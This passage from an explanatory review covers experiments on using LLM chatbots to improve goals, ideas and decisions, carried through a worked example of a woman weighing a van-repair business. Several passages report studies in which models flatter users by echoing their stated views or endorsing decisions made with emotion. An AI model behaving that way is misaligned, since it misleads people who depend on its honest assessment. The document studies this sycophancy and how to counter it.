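Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for plans of action in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*. They had 543 people set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or getting a promotion, and write an if-then plan for reaching it. An if-then plan links a situation to an action, for example "If it is Saturday at eight, I will park the van outside the station."

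A scripted chatbot that guided people step by step, without an LLM, led to better goals and plans than in the control group, which answered two fixed questions. Feedback from an LLM on vague or missing details improved them further, but suggestions made no difference to the main measures of quality. None of the methods made people more committed to their goals or more determined to act.

Some of the improvement in quality is to be expected, because the researchers rated how specific the goals and plans were, and the chatbot's feedback prompted people to add exactly those specifics. They did not measure whether people reached their goals. Maier and Feuerriegel also worked on the previous experiments, so the agreement between those results and this one is not fully independent.

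### Exploring before refining

A chatbot can also keep people from settling on its first answer by showing them several directions before it produces a finished result. Wen and colleagues built HAICo, a tool that does this for images. It first shows short idea cards, many from distant subjects such as mythology or internet jokes, and makes a picture only when the user picks one. In a separate refining mode, the user says what to change and chooses between specific options. The user can go back to the cards at any time.

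The researchers had 24 people make posters with both HAICo and ChatGPT, in varying order. Both tools used GPT-5.

| | HAICo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas explored per person | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Requests for changes per idea | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Novelty of the posters (1–5) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Ease of use (0–100) | 81 | 64 |

Posters made with HAICo and ChatGPT were about equally useful for promoting their message, such as spending less time on phones. HAICo took about 14 seconds to produce its first ideas, and people found it easier to use overall than ChatGPT. Some felt they were only picking from its ideas, while others felt more in control than with ChatGPT. Five people said ChatGPT was still useful when they already knew exactly what they wanted.

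This evidence is promising but limited. The two tools differed in many ways besides the separate modes, and four of the five people who rated the posters had also taken part in the experiment, although they did not know which tool had produced each poster. Nobody seems to have tested a similar tool for business plans. Ana can imitate such a tool by asking a chatbot for short descriptions of several options and telling it not to develop any of them yet.

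### Making answers harder to accept

Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, tried to slow people down by making a chatbot's answers harder to follow. Six designers worked on four seven-minute tasks with GPT-4o. In the first task, they saw normal answers. In the second, the tool hid every other word. In the third, it showed the words one at a time, and in the fourth, it gave only a cryptic metaphor.

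Some designers used the gaps well, picking out keywords from the broken text or thinking of their own ideas while waiting. One said of the metaphors, "It didn't give me the answer, so I had to make it." But two of the six disliked the whole approach. One of them had copied the chatbot's answers word for word in the normal version, so the people who most need slowing down may be the least willing to accept it.

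The experiment shows how people can react to obstacles, but not whether obstacles improve their ideas, because the researchers did not measure the quality of the ideas. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the frustration with the metaphors. Ana could get a similar pause just by writing down her own answer before she reads the chatbot's.

### Chatbots as critics

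A chatbot instructed to disagree could counter early approval of a plan by raising objections before the user commits to it. It could also offset sycophancy, since it can't simply repeat what the user hopes to hear.

The clearest effect on decisions appears in groups. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 groups of three strangers, who had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so they could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion and could summarise what people had said, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not know which candidate was best.

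All three members chose the right candidate in 57% of the groups with GPT-5 and 33% of the groups without it. People with GPT-5 did not find the task more demanding. The result was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, but people preferred group messages.

It is unclear how much the arguments for another candidate contributed, because the same groups also got summaries and encouragement. The groups with GPT-5 were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members agreed, part of the gain may come from GPT-5 helping people agree. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot could help when Ana discusses her plan with others. It could encourage the quiet friend, who knows that the town is about to close its bicycle lanes, to speak up.

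The best evidence on people working alone is the number-rule experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. More people found the rule when GPT-5.1 was told to contradict their guesses, but random examples worked about twice as well, so a chatbot critic may be a poor substitute for unselected evidence.

On a design task, criticism changed details more than decisions. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reflected without help and another worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people affected. A third group received objections from an adversarial version of GPT-4.1, which spoke on behalf of people such as city staff or elderly residents.

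| | Reflection alone | Written prompts | Adversarial chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Change in overall direction, self-rated (1–7) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The chatbot and the written prompts both led to more editing, and the difference between them could be due to chance. A page of good questions may therefore prompt nearly as much editing as an AI critic. Neither made students change direction more than reflection alone did, and nobody rated the final designs blind, so the extra edits may not have improved the designs.

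The students could also mark parts of their design that they did not want the chatbot to challenge, and 11 of the 15 did this to protect existing ideas. Ana might do the same with the van, the part of her plan that most needs challenging. Some students felt more confident because they had "tested" their ideas against the chatbot. Han and Martelaro warn that made-up objections can't replace asking the people concerned. Ana could answer every objection a chatbot raises and still not know whether commuters will pay her.

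Chatbots that act as critics can have other drawbacks. One student felt discouraged because the chatbot attacked everything, and people in Naveed and Fain's experiments were less satisfied with the version that put accuracy first. *It makes you think* (2025) tested a milder approach, giving 24 people an AI that attached short critiques to its own suggestions. Participants showed signs of thinking more critically, but the researchers did not measure how large the effect was.

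A chatbot's objections can also change someone's mind when the original choice was fine. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), an LLM's counterarguments sometimes reversed people's judgements on moral dilemmas that have no correct answer. People who were unsure of their judgement were more likely to switch. If Ana drops the van after hearing five objections, she may only have been unsure about it.

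### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. It might work well with an agreeable chatbot, because doing what the user asks requires the chatbot to list problems. No published experiment seems to have tested premortems led by a chatbot, so this is a guess.

The closest example is FlexMind, a tool that Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaffolding Flexible Ideation Workflows with AI in Creative Problem-Solving*. When a user clicks on an idea, the tool uses OpenAI's o1 model to list the idea's risks and possible fixes. For the idea of cleaning laundry with a lemon spray, it listed the risk that the spray might not clean well enough and suggested a finer mist. Three people tried the tool and said it helped them spot risks quickly, but they worked on one problem with it and a different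 problem without it. This is too little evidence to say whether FlexMind improves decisions.

A premortem also has the same weakness as asking for encouragement. A chatbot can find five reasons why a plan might fail as easily for a good plan as for a bad one, so Ana can't tell much from the list about how likely hers is to fail. She should treat it as a list of things to check. If the chatbot says she may not be allowed to trade outside the station, she can call the town hall to ask.

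### Hiding the preferred option

A chatbot can't lean towards the user's favourite option if it doesn't know which one that is. Withholding that preference could help, since users' stated opinions influenced the answers of all 14 models tested in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), even on factual questions. Telling a model to be objective only partly fixes this. On one of Naveed and Fain's tests, telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first reduced how often it agreed with users' stated views from 72% to 55%.

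Showing emotion can have a similar effect. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) used cases much like Ana's. In one, an office worker wants to write full-time but has about 500 followers, earns $75 a month from writing and has savings for six months. Five of the six models were more likely to endorse the decision when the user expressed emotion, even though the facts were the same. Claude Opus showed no significant change.

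These tests used simulated users, and there seems to be no experiment on whether people decide better when they hide their preference. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people could edit an opening message that stated their leaning, would be easy to adapt. A new version could leave that statement out for a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two groups' decisions.

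Hiding a preference also withholds relevant information. If Ana loves working outdoors, she has a good reason to prefer the van. She could describe her options neutrally at first and mention what she enjoys once the chatbot has compared their costs and risks.

### One plan, step by step

Suppose Ana takes home $3,000 a month as a bookkeeper. The table shows one way she could use a chatbot to decide about the van, though nobody has tested the whole sequence.

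| Step | What Ana does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find options | Writes down five options, then asks the chatbot for twenty more | Partly tested: experiments support each half, but not the combination |
| 2. Develop a few | Has the chatbot ask her questions about the van, a station stall and a contract with an employer | Tested on short ideas by Maier and colleagues |
| 3. Compare them | Describes all three neutrally in a new chat | Inference from tests on models |
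| 4. Check the figures | Asks how many repairs would cover the van and replace her pay | Tested on short tasks with a correct answer by Conlon and Schwardmann |
| 5. Imagine failure | Asks why the van might have closed after a year, and checks the reasons she can | Inference |
| 6. Try it out | Decides how many repairs a day would be enough, then rents a van for three Saturdays | Inference, with some support from the number-rule experiment |
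| 7. Plan what to do next | Writes an if-then plan and asks for feedback on anything vague | Tested by Schimpf and colleagues for the quality of plans, but not for results |

Step 4 changes the plan most. Ana had worked out that she needed 50 repairs a month to break even, but those repairs would cover only the van. To replace her pay as well, she needs ($1,500 + $3,000) / $30 = 150 repairs a month, or about seven on each of 22 working days.

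On her three Saturdays she does three, five and four repairs. At that average of four a day, she would do 88 a month and have $1,140 left after paying for the van, which is $1,860 less than she earns now. But most commuters travel on weekdays, so Saturdays may be a poor guide. She therefore writes for step 7: "If I average at least seven repairs a day during a week's leave in May, I will plan my resignation. If not, I will keep my job and ask two large employers about a contract."
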